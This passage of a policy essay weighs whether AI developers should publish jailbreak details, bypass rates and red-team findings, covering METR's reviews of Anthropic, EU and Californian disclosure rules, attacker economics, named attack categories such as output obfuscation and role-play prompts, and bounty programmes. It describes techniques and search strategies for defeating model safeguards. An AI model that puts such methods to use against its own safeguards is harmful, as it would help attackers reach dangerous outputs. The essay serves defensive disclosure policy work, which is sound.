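METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can publish their conclusions even when the company controls which evidence they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

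In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on that basis by 11 December.

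In this case, Anthropic was protecting itself from competitors rather than protecting the public from attackers. The case for secrecy is stronger for a working jailbreak, because each additional reader could leak it and a committee can do its job without seeing the prompts. But the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the hours they took are much less useful to an attacker, so a company that redacted those details would need a different justification.

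Assessors can also judge a developer's redactions. Anthropic gave METR (2026) the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's March review considered how much Anthropic had removed and whether its public reasons for doing so were sound. The same approach would work for OpenAI's internal safeguards report. An assessor could confirm, without revealing the missing parts, that they would help attackers.

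An assessor's agreement with a developer is more credible if the assessor sometimes disagrees. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. METR had seen a private version of the report and other internal data, and it was free to publish the disagreement.

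Critics think this arrangement still isn't independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a building with AI lab employees. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which ruled out a veto, but the point about authority still applies. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, but examiners can rely on the law if a bank refuses to cooperate, while METR can only publish a complaint or leave. A company can also reduce voluntary access, as Anthropic reportedly did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK testers before release. Anthropic set 15 December as its target for proposing how governments could support evaluators'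 access, funding and independence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute, so talk of "auditing" is premature. If standards depend on assessors' private judgement, other researchers can't examine the reasoning or improve on it. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where measurement methods are much less settled than for jailbreaks. A claim about safeguards can be quite precise, but only if the company states the test conditions.

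### What European and Californian rules require

Two sets of rules require developers to publish information about their safeguards, but neither requires them to publish a bypass rate. The European set is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

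Signatories write a detailed report on each such model for the European Commission's AI Office, covering the risk assessment, the safeguards and their limitations. The AI Office receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. The code also calls for safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking, but sets no maximum failure rate.

The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but companies may remove material that would make the safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't need to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. A company could therefore meet the code's publication requirements with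 a paragraph saying that experts tested its classifiers and found the remaining risk acceptable.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they reduce these risks and how they use third parties to assess whether those measures work. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This definition includes expert-level help with a biological weapon but would exclude many of the answers in Franco's study, such as insults or bad medical advice.

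| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A summary with high-level descriptions, where necessary | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Who gets the full version | The AI Office | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep it for five years |
| Grounds for removing material | Keeping safeguards effective, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and compliance with other laws |

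Both sets of rules let a developer withhold working prompts and techniques. They also have a commercial exception, which is harder for outsiders to assess. A developer might argue that its bypass rate is sensitive because rivals would quote it in their advertising. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring the developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Investigators can also ask for the unredacted copy later.

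SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An invented bypass rate would probably violate the law, but it is less clear whether a true rate from an easy test would, because the company could say that it described the test accurately and readers misunderstood it.

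### Whether published figures build trust

People who favour publication often say it builds trust. Publishing figures can give outsiders good reason to trust a company if it makes it possible to prove the company wrong. Whether it does depends on what the company claims.

| Developer's claim | Could an outsider's test refute it? |
|---|---|
| The safeguards block every request of this kind | Yes, with one confirmed success |
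| The bypass rate on this test is 5% | Yes, with the same conditions and enough requests |
| The new model resists these attacks better than the old one | Yes, with the same attacker and grader for both |
| Our testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours | No, only someone with the test records could |
| Monitoring would catch a real attacker in time | Hardly, unless the tester may behave like a criminal |

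A fairly small number of requests can be enough to check a claimed rate. Suppose Halden claims a rate of 5%, and an outsider repeats the test with 200 requests and defeats the safeguards on 20. If the true rate were 5%, 20 or more successes would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so Halden would need to explain the difference. With 2 successes in 20 requests, the outsider's rate would also be 10%, but a result at least that high would occur 26% of the time by chance.

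In practice, Halden would first respond that the outsider used different requests or a more lenient judge. A percentage published without details of the test is almost impossible to refute, because any conflicting result might come from a different test. Even a low percentage therefore gives people little reason to trust a company. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of evaluation in general that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights.

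Even if outsiders find no fault with a published rate, it doesn't show that the harmful answers would have been useful to a criminal, or that future attacks will fail as often as those tested. A low rate also doesn't show that the company would have published a high one. An assessor with access to all the tests can address that last doubt, which is a reason to combine public figures with confidential review.

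No well-known study has measured whether publishing bypass rates changes how much people trust a company. The usual argument for publication is that a company has more reason to be accurate if it expects outsiders to check its figures. It is plausible that this makes the company more trustworthy, but that doesn't show that people trust it more. Publication could even reduce trust, since a company that reports a 5% bypass rate may look worse to a casual reader than a rival that reports only that it tested "extensively".

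Researchers could test whether publishing figures on how often safeguards are defeated helps readers judge models. They would give one group system cards with the figures and another group the same cards without them, for several models whose safeguards differ in known ways, then ask both groups how much they trusted each model. The figures would be useful if readers who saw them were better at telling the strong safeguards from the weak ones. Higher trust overall would be a poor measure of success, since some of the models would not deserve it.

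## What published results give an attacker

The figures that help a customer judge a model can also help an attacker plan. How much they help depends on how much time and money the attacker would otherwise need to learn the same thing, and how many accounts they would have closed in the process. Some facts take almost no effort to learn, while others take weeks of skilled work.

### Existence, rates and effort

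If Halden admits only that testers got past its safeguards, an attacker learns very little. UK AISI has jailbroken every model it has tested, so anyone can assume that some method works on Halden's. The admission is more useful to an attacker if it concerns a new model and comes before the fix, because it suggests that someone who works on an attack now will succeed.

An attacker can use a published bypass rate to estimate how many attempts a bypass will take. At 1% per attempt, the first success takes 100 attempts on average, and at 0.001% it takes 100,000. The chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts, so even a low rate can encourage an attacker to keep trying. An organised group can make large numbers of attempts without much difficulty. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically and cycle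 through them to get around usage limits, and a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws.

However, Halden's 31% is the success rate of a jailbreak that the attacker doesn't have. An attacker with different ideas might succeed on none of the same requests, or on nearly all of them. A published rate is more useful to an attacker when the attack is a standard program that anyone can run, as in Franco's study. Someone planning to use that study's branching search for cyberattacks would expect to succeed about once every nine requests on Claude Opus 4.8 and once every 240 on Claude Fable 5, so they would start with Opus 4.8, the older model.

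The attacker could find the first of those rates without help in a few dozen runs. Finding the second would take hundreds of runs, each with many prompts that might get the account closed. Bare rates probably help attackers most by letting them compare models. Unfortunately, those comparisons are also what a careful customer most wants to see.

Attackers can use published effort figures to estimate how long an attack will take, which can encourage or discourage them. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers spent an average of 27 hours, by their own count, developing each universal attack on Anthropic's first design, and 100 hours on the only one against the next design. Someone who would have given up after one fruitless day might carry on after reading the first figure, but might never start after reading the second. An amateur would still have to guess how much slower than the testers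 they would be.

### What naming the category saves

An attack category narrows the search. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that there are 20 categories of attack, that exactly one of them works on Halden's model, and that each is equally likely to be the one. An attacker needs 10 hours to test a category. The working category is equally likely to turn up anywhere in the attacker's order of search, so its average position is halfway between first and twentieth:

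$$10\times\frac{1+20}{2}=105\text{ hours}$$

If one sentence in Halden's system card names the category, the attacker tests only that one and needs 10 hours instead of 105.

An attacker saves much less time if Halden fixes the weakness before publishing. Suppose the fix works, but one of the other 19 categories still gets through. An attacker who has read about the fix skips the named category and searches the rest, which takes 100 hours on average, compared with 105 without the announcement. An attacker who thinks there is a 30% chance that the fix failed is better off testing the named category first and searching the others only if it doesn't work. That takes 10 hours plus a 70% chance of another 100, or 80 hours on average.

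| What the attacker knows | Expected search |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 105 hours |
| The category, and that Halden hasn't fixed it | 10 hours |
| The category, with a 30% chance that the fix failed | 80 hours |
| The category, and that the fix worked | 100 hours |

Naming a category also saves attackers less time when it is familiar, because they start with what they know. If an attacker already gives the right category a 50% chance and tests it first, the search would take an expected 60 hours without Halden's help, so naming the category saves 50 hours instead of 95. Familiar ideas still often work. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

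Halden's fix protects only Halden's customers. If a rival's model has the same weakness, an attacker who knows the category can still find it in 10 hours. Suppose there are five rivals, each with a 40% chance of sharing the weakness. If those chances are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one rival shares it, and the attacker can test all five in 50 hours. So a company that has fixed its own product may see no harm in naming the category, even though most of the remaining risk falls on other companies' users.

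Other companies could hear about a flaw before it is published. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, proposes standard reports on AI flaws. Each report would explain how to reproduce the flaw and, for harmful outputs, how often they occur. One purpose is to identify flaws that carry over from one system to another. A private report like this can contain much more than a company would want to print in a system card.

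### Techniques and working prompts

An attacker who uses a published technique does not have to invent one, but may still have work to do. The time needed to invent an attack presumably accounts for much of the difference between 10 minutes and seven hours in UK AISI's 2025 comparison.

A working prompt removes most of the remaining labour and the need for skill. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes judging jailbreaks partly by how many people can obtain or reproduce them. Its scale starts with a single sophisticated team and distinguishes openly published techniques from openly published prompts. This distinction makes sense because someone who couldn't follow a technical paper can still copy a prompt.

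Published prompts stop working sooner than published techniques, though. The developer can test the exact prompt at once and train its safeguards against similar ones. When Anthropic's unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5, none worked. A technique is harder to block because an attacker can rewrite the prompt each time the developer blocks a version. On a well-maintained commercial model, a published prompt may help many people for a few days, while a technique may help fewer people for much longer. On open-weight models, either can keep working indefinitely.

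### Two categories named in January 2026

When Anthropic announced its second generation of misuse classifiers in January 2026, it named two categories of attack that had defeated the first: reconstruction and output obfuscation. In the post, Anthropic describes each category in a few sentences and gives an example. It leaves out the working jailbreaks behind the 13 high-risk findings and doesn't say what else it held back. Of the six levels, readers got the attack category and a hint of the technique.

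Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much such attacks reduce answer quality. They tested two attacks that combined the two methods. One cut the model's score on science questions by more than half, and the other by about a third. Cunningham and colleagues concluded, as an attacker could, that the choice of variant matters a great deal, and warned that attackers could probably find variants that preserve more of the model's ability.

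How much this helped anyone attack Claude depends on whether the older classifiers were still in use, and Anthropic doesn't say in the post when it retired them. The new system ran on real traffic for the month from 1 December 2025. The post calls this a "deployment", but Cunningham and colleagues call it a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system processes real requests while something else decides what to block. So a different safeguard was probably protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December. It could have been the first-generation design or one of the two intermediate designs that Anthropic had built to deal with these attacks.

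Even if the old system was gone, Anthropic had only reduced the weakness. The post doesn't say whether the one high-risk vulnerability testers found in the final system belonged to either category. Anthropic also lists training models to resist obfuscation as future research, which suggests it doesn't consider that problem solved. This case is closest to the third row of the table above, where a fix exists but may not hold.

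However, neither idea was obscure. Researchers had been disguising requests in codes for years, so a competent attacker would have tried something similar early on. Anthropic also traced part of the weakness to checking prompts and answers separately, so other developers who did the same could look for it in their own systems. The publication probably helped defenders more than attackers, but this judgement would change if many of Anthropic's customers still relied on the first-generation classifiers that month.

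### What others have withheld

In August 2025 a safety researcher was building software to generate examples of misbehaving AI agents, which would be used to train monitoring systems. A few weeks later the researcher realised that the software's prompt, with small changes, was a universal jailbreak. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two or three hours. About three days of further checks showed that it worked on three of four leading models without adjustment.

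The researcher first contacted the developers that had a channel for such reports, then published results for 23 models but not the prompt. The public account gives success rates by model and lists the general techniques, all of which were already in the research literature. It doesn't explain how the prompt combines them, and it reports which parts of the prompt mattered but identifies them only by number. Developers and government institutes can ask for a fuller private report.

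The researcher was unsure whether even these results were safe to publish. The success rates ranged from zero for several recent Anthropic models to nearly 100% for some open-weight ones, so attackers can see which models to try. Every component of the attack was already public, so only the combination could be kept secret, and that leaves an attacker less to work out than a new technique would. But publishing the rates also puts pressure on the developers of the models with the weakest safeguards and shows that better safeguards are possible.

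The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) begins with four UK AISI experts tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. The newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. An attacker who knew the name would still lack the institute's custom software, which had sent thousands of automated prompts, so withholding the name probably protects less than withholding a prompt would. It also prevents customers from telling whether they use the affected model and outsiders from checking whether its developer has fixed it. Still, a newspaper can reasonably prefer to be too careful when the subject is a biological weapon and the weakness may still be unfixed. The newspaper did name OpenAI's ChatGPT when it reported that the same team had got past the chatbot's cyber safeguards.

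In February 2026 UK AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated attack on the classifiers of two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the paper, the institute shared the results with both companies before publication, and both developed measures against the attack. The institute published the attack's success rates but withheld the working attack text, the code and some details of the algorithm. It also told other developers what kind of monitoring would help.

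UK AISI has some evidence that a description alone was hard to use. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. CNAS credits the method with beginning "a new era of easier jailbreak discovery", but UK AISI found both of the jailbreaks it cites, those of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. These examples may show that discovery became easier for the method's inventors, who have the withheld parts, but not that it became easier for anyone else. The time the researcher needed is a better guide to what outsiders gained in the first months, though it is only one person's experience, and more capable AI models may since have shortened the work.

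### Whether safeguards should rely on secrecy

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Security engineers have since applied the idea to many kinds of systems. A system that is safe only while nobody knows how it works will fail when somebody finds out, and its owner may not notice. Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes the designers missed.

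Anthropic was similarly open about the design of its new classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues disclosed which model they adapted for the second-stage classifier, the share of traffic the first stage passes to it (about 5.5%), and the formula for the final score, which is 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. An attacker can do little with these numbers because the product doesn't show users either score.

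Safeguards for language models differ from ciphers because they have no part that a developer can replace as easily as a key. When a cipher's key leaks, its owner chooses a new one and the cipher is as strong as before. CNAS explains that a model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples, and that no model generalises from examples perfectly. Some part of the boundary will therefore always be open to attack. When a developer knows of such a weakness but can't fix it, publishing a technique that exploits it gives attackers a method they can keep using.

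People disagree about how long repairs take, and so about how long secrecy must last. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong approach to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave think repairs can be much quicker. The response to UK AISI's attack gives their view some support, since both companies had specific measures by the time the institute published, though neither has shown that its measures are complete.

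Opinions also differ on whether the processes for disclosing flaws in ordinary software can be adapted to AI. *Position* (2024), a paper on reporting AI security problems, argues that adapting existing processes is "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability in an AI system. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI were more hopeful in September 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought bug bounties for safeguards could help in the same way that vulnerability disclosure helps secure ordinary software.

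Secrecy also wears out, because other people may find the same weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that someone independently discovers Halden's jailbreak once every 90 days on average, with the same chance every day. The probability that nobody has found it after t days is

$$P(\text{still secret})=e^{-t/90}$$

After 30 days there is a 72% chance that nobody else has found the secret, and after a year the chance is less than 2%. Keeping it secret for a month while Halden makes repairs would probably protect its customers, but a permanent ban on publication would mostly protect Halden's reputation. Nobody knows the true rate of rediscovery, but it did happen with the withheld cross-model jailbreak, when another jailbreaker, working independently, later published a prompt that used a similar idea.

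A company can follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing every working prompt, as long as it builds safeguards that would survive publication. Halden can keep a jailbreak private during repairs while assuming that attackers will soon have it, and can rely on account monitoring and access limits to contain the damage. Withholding bypass rates and effort figures is harder to reconcile with the principle, because outsiders then can't tell whether the safeguards depend on secrecy.

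### What attackers are known to have used

The clearest evidence concerns published prompts and comes from a January 2025 Google report on how government-backed hackers and other malicious groups had used its Gemini model. According to Fortune (2025), one group tried several publicly available jailbreak prompts to get code for a tool that overwhelms websites with traffic. Google had seen only a "handful" of such cases, all low-effort, according to Computer Weekly. In one, hackers copied public prompts into Gemini and added their own basic instructions. Gemini wrote some routine conversion code but refused a follow-up request.

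So attackers do use prompts that other people have published. The same report is weaker evidence that publication causes harm, since Google said its safeguards had held. But Google could describe only the attempts it noticed, and it would be less likely to notice a jailbreak that worked well.

By May 2026 some hackers were writing their own prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found state-linked groups giving Gemini a false professional role, such as a security expert, to get help finding flaws in routers and other devices. It calls this a simple form of attack. People have known about such role-playing for years, and an attacker wouldn't need a system card to think of it.

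Terrorist groups seem to learn mainly from each other. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises a British study based on the accounts of former Boko Haram members. They said foreign operatives came to the group's camps between 2023 and 2025, handed out laptops and taught commanders how to prompt and jailbreak AI models. Around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. These accounts show that jailbreaking skills reach dangerous people, but they do not show where the trainers learned them.

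DW cites the researchers Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, who saw supporters of extremist groups exchanging prompts and links to conversations online, discussing how to get the answers they wanted, and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. A working prompt can spread quickly this way, whether it came from a research paper or a supporter's own experiments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks, but do not trace the jailbreaks to any published test.

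None of these cases involves an attacker who chose a model because of its published bypass rate, or who started from an attack category in a developer's report. Such cases would be hard to detect even if they were common, because a developer can't tell which readers of its system card are hostile and sees only the prompts they send afterwards. The argument that publication helps attackers is therefore based on observed behaviour for prompts, but on reasoning like the search illustration for rates and effort figures.

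Developers could partly fill this gap from their own records. Anthropic could count how many accounts tried reconstruction or output obfuscation attacks in the weeks before and after its January 2026 post, and compare the change with the change for a type of attack the post didn't name. A rise in only the named types would suggest that attackers had read the post. Anthropic would have to use the same detector throughout, because a classifier newly trained to recognise those attacks would detect more of them even if attempts had not increased.

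## Reporting, fixing and then publishing a bypass

Anyone who wants to publish a jailbreak safely has to wait until it is fixed, because attackers gain most from a weakness that is still open. Suppose a researcher outside Halden discovers a new jailbreak. The researcher privately sends Halden the prompts, the answers and the exact model version. Halden's staff reproduce the result, grade how serious it is, change the safeguards, and then attack the changed system to see whether the jailbreak still works. Nobody publishes an account of the jailbreak until these steps are done.

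This can go wrong before Halden starts on a fix. A jailbreak that worked for the researcher may fail when Halden's staff try it, because a model's answers vary or because the staff are unknowingly testing a different version. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model's version, how the user reached it (through a website or another company's product, for instance) and where the user was. Most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

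Requiring attacks to reproduce reliably makes reports easier to check but excludes some real dangers. OpenAI's public safety bounty (OpenAI, 2026) only accepts reports of hidden text hijacking a user's AI agent if the attack works at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten and reaches 1,000 users would still hijack about 100 agents.

Grading also takes work, because staff must find out how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do. After one report about Claude Fable 5, Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the US government, Amazon and others, and ran the same tasks on weaker models for comparison.

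### How coordinated disclosure works for software

Software companies and researchers have followed a similar sequence for decades. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. If CERT/CC accepts a case, it tries to contact the software's maker and plans a date to publish a note about the flaw. If the company replies, CERT/CC can help it develop and test a patch and notify other companies whose products are affected.

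CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* usually sets publication for 45 days after a flaw is reported, whether or not a patch exists. The centre may publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the fix means changing an established standard. When CERT/CC announced the 45-day rule in 2000, Government Technology reported that the centre said it would continue to withhold exploits (code that shows how to use a flaw).

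The deadline stops a company from burying a report by ignoring it. It also helps customers, who can install the patch or, if there isn't one, stop using the vulnerable feature. Customers of a hosted model have nothing to install, so publishing Halden's open jailbreak in full after 45 days would pressure Halden but otherwise mainly help attackers. A deadline could still apply to less dangerous information. For example, Halden might have to admit after 45 days that a serious jailbreak remained open, while the technique stayed private.

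Anthropic sets deadlines when it reports a flaw in someone else's software. If the maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and to publish when the deadline expires. Once a patch exists, it generally waits another 30 days before giving full technical details. Anthropic commits to less in its public bounty for flaws in its own infrastructure and code, where it promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to act promptly, but sets no deadline for a fix.

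### Why a fix may not hold

A programmer who finds that a program lacks a check can add it and run a test to confirm that the flaw is gone. Repairs to a machine-learning model are less certain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data rather than a programmer's logic shape such a model, so its weaknesses are often harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit.

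If Halden retrains its classifier on the researcher's prompts, the classifier will probably block those prompts and some others like them. Halden has to test the classifier to find out how far the protection extends. Suppose it blocks all 50 reported prompts, but the researcher then writes 100 new versions of the same idea and 30 succeed. An attacker who knows the idea needs three or four versions on average to get through. If only 2 of the 100 succeed, the attacker needs about 50, which gives account monitoring a fair chance of detecting the attempts. In both cases Halden could truthfully announce that it had blocked every reported prompt.

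Halden could instead make the classifier more likely to block anything resembling the attack, but it would then block more harmless requests too. If the change added 0.1 percentage points to the refusal rate on ten million harmless requests a day, 10,000 more of them would be refused daily. Few software patches disrupt legitimate use in this way. A proper retest therefore includes the original prompts, harmless requests, and new versions of the attack, preferably written by someone who didn't build the fix.

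UK AISI's experience supports this caution. Its testers found new universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after every round of fixes, and they couldn't verify OpenAI's final changes to GPT-5.5.

Old jailbreaks can also work on new models. 0DIN, a bounty programme that collects jailbreaks for many companies' models, runs its whole catalogue against each new release. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though Anthropic took Fable 5 offline before 0DIN had finished testing it. The drop suggests that Anthropic got much better at stopping known techniques. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say what each jailbreak unlocked, and 0DIN has a scanning product to promote. It's also unclear how many of the 11 had been reported to Anthropic, so it may never have tried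 to fix them.

### The channels open in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that unlock help with biological weapons, but only from people they have accepted. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Successful applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), published in April, required a tester to get answers to five biology questions with one prompt, in a new chat, without triggering moderation. Its NDA covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI (2025) had used the same wording for an earlier challenge with ten questions.

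Anthropic's weapons bounty also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear topics. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) launched a version in which invited researchers attacked classifiers it had not yet released, for rewards of up to $25,000. The secrecy terms apply even to jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed.

Anthropic is a partial exception to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher who isn't accepted, or won't sign, has nowhere to safely disclose a jailbreak of this kind to developers. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for submitting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, and its help centre still listed the page in November 2026. The rules of its security bounty also give an email address for jailbreak reports. But on the form's page, Anthropic doesn't promise to reply to reports or to explain how it grades them, and it doesn't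 say whether reporters may publish, so an outsider can submit a report without knowing whether anyone will act on it.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open. It pays nothing, and it launched on HackerOne in the summer of 2026 alongside a draft scale for grading severity. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

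Elsewhere, official programmes mostly exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all do so. Longpre and colleagues found that Google sends reports of content violations to separate channels. OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude jailbreaks from their public safety and security bounties, so the private programmes matter more than their size suggests.

| Channel | Who can report | Which jailbreaks | Can the finder publish? |
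|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Universal, biology | No, under the April 2026 terms |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Invited researchers | Universal, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear | Only with consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's public form | Anyone | Universal, biological threats | Not stated |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
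| Public security or safety bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic | Researchers who follow the rules | None | Does not apply |
| Disclosure programmes at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Varies | None | Does not apply |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two routes Google offers instead, which are marking an answer as unsafe with a "thumbs-down" and filing a legal complaint about it. Neither lets the user describe how the jailbreak works, and the "thumbs-down" brings no acknowledgement. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI provides. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, but a working process should have caught a report that serious.

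Smaller companies often have no process for reporting flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report any kind of flaw. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Researchers may also worry about breaking the rules, since trying to get harmful answers violates most developers' usage policies. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its security bounty's policy, but jailbreaks are outside that bounty's scope, so it is unclear whether the promise covers people who report them. In March 2025, Stanford CRFM called for a new standard of protection for outside researchers.

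### Who gains from indefinite secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a finder should keep quiet while a company works on a fix, but they object to silence with no end date. Once the fix works, continued secrecy spares the company embarrassment without protecting the public from that jailbreak. It can also leave other companies' users exposed. A participant who discovers that the same jailbreak works on a rival's model may not be free to tell the rival, because the NDAs don't clearly permit it. An agreement that prevents such a warning is hard to defend on safety grounds because it leaves a known danger in place.

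Few fixes are complete, which is some reason to keep a technique private even after the company has dealt with the reported prompts. It doesn't justify hiding the date of the fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the companies' control over grading makes the silence worse, because a participant who thinks a finding was marked down can't take the dispute to anyone else. Gleave's experience at FAR.AI suggests that good contacts don't solve the problem. Developers listen, but they dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest here, because the changes they propose would give outside testers more influence.

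Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument about liability is more speculative. If a company records that someone warned it about a dangerous jailbreak, a victim's lawyers could use the record to show negligence, so the company may prefer not to acknowledge the report. They cite legal scholars who gave a similar warning in 2024, and OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm, which OpenAI later stopped supporting. The testimony shows that a developer cares about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a report because of it. Ignoring a report is legally risky too, because the reporter keeps a dated copy, and even an automated reply proves that the message arrived.

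Some confidentiality is justified, especially in biology. Participants in these bounties may see dangerous answers, and a leak can't be undone. Defenders can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model helped to find, but they have no comparable fix for a newly described pathogen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than about biological ones because the suspension of Fable 5 put it under pressure. That may be true, but the difference in harm would justify some of the extra openness anyway.

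Vetting and NDAs also let a company give testers more access. Anthropic gave its 2025 participants early access to unreleased safeguards and said keeping the programme small would let it give timely feedback. A company that expected the press to report every finding might invite fewer people.

On the other hand, an NDA deters some people. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Readers of the technology forum Hacker News were largely critical of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, and one who claimed relevant interests thought the NDA was a lot to ask. Forum comments are a poor sample of expert biologists, but they suggest that a company can't judge how many jailbreaks exist from the number submitted by people who signed its NDA.

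Google keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because it thinks they take a long time to fix. If a repair takes a year, a 45-day deadline would force Google either to keep asking for extensions or to let others publish a weakness it hadn't fixed. OpenAI seems to make a similar distinction in its public safety bounty, where it will consider unlisted flaws if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". But slow repairs are a reason to set longer deadlines rather than to refuse reports. Google could use a detailed report to watch for the attack and close accounts long before it had retrained a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that fixes can be quick, but their argument would be more persuasive with figures for how long fixes have taken and how well they held up.

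### Embargoes, grading rules and a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to change their NDAs immediately. The new agreements would let researchers tell governments and other affected companies without waiting, and publish general accounts of the work after an embargo.

The length of the embargo is harder to settle when several companies share a weakness. Suppose five do, and each has an 80% chance of fixing it within 45 days. If those chances are independent, the probability that all five finish in time is

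$$0.8^5\approx 33\%$$

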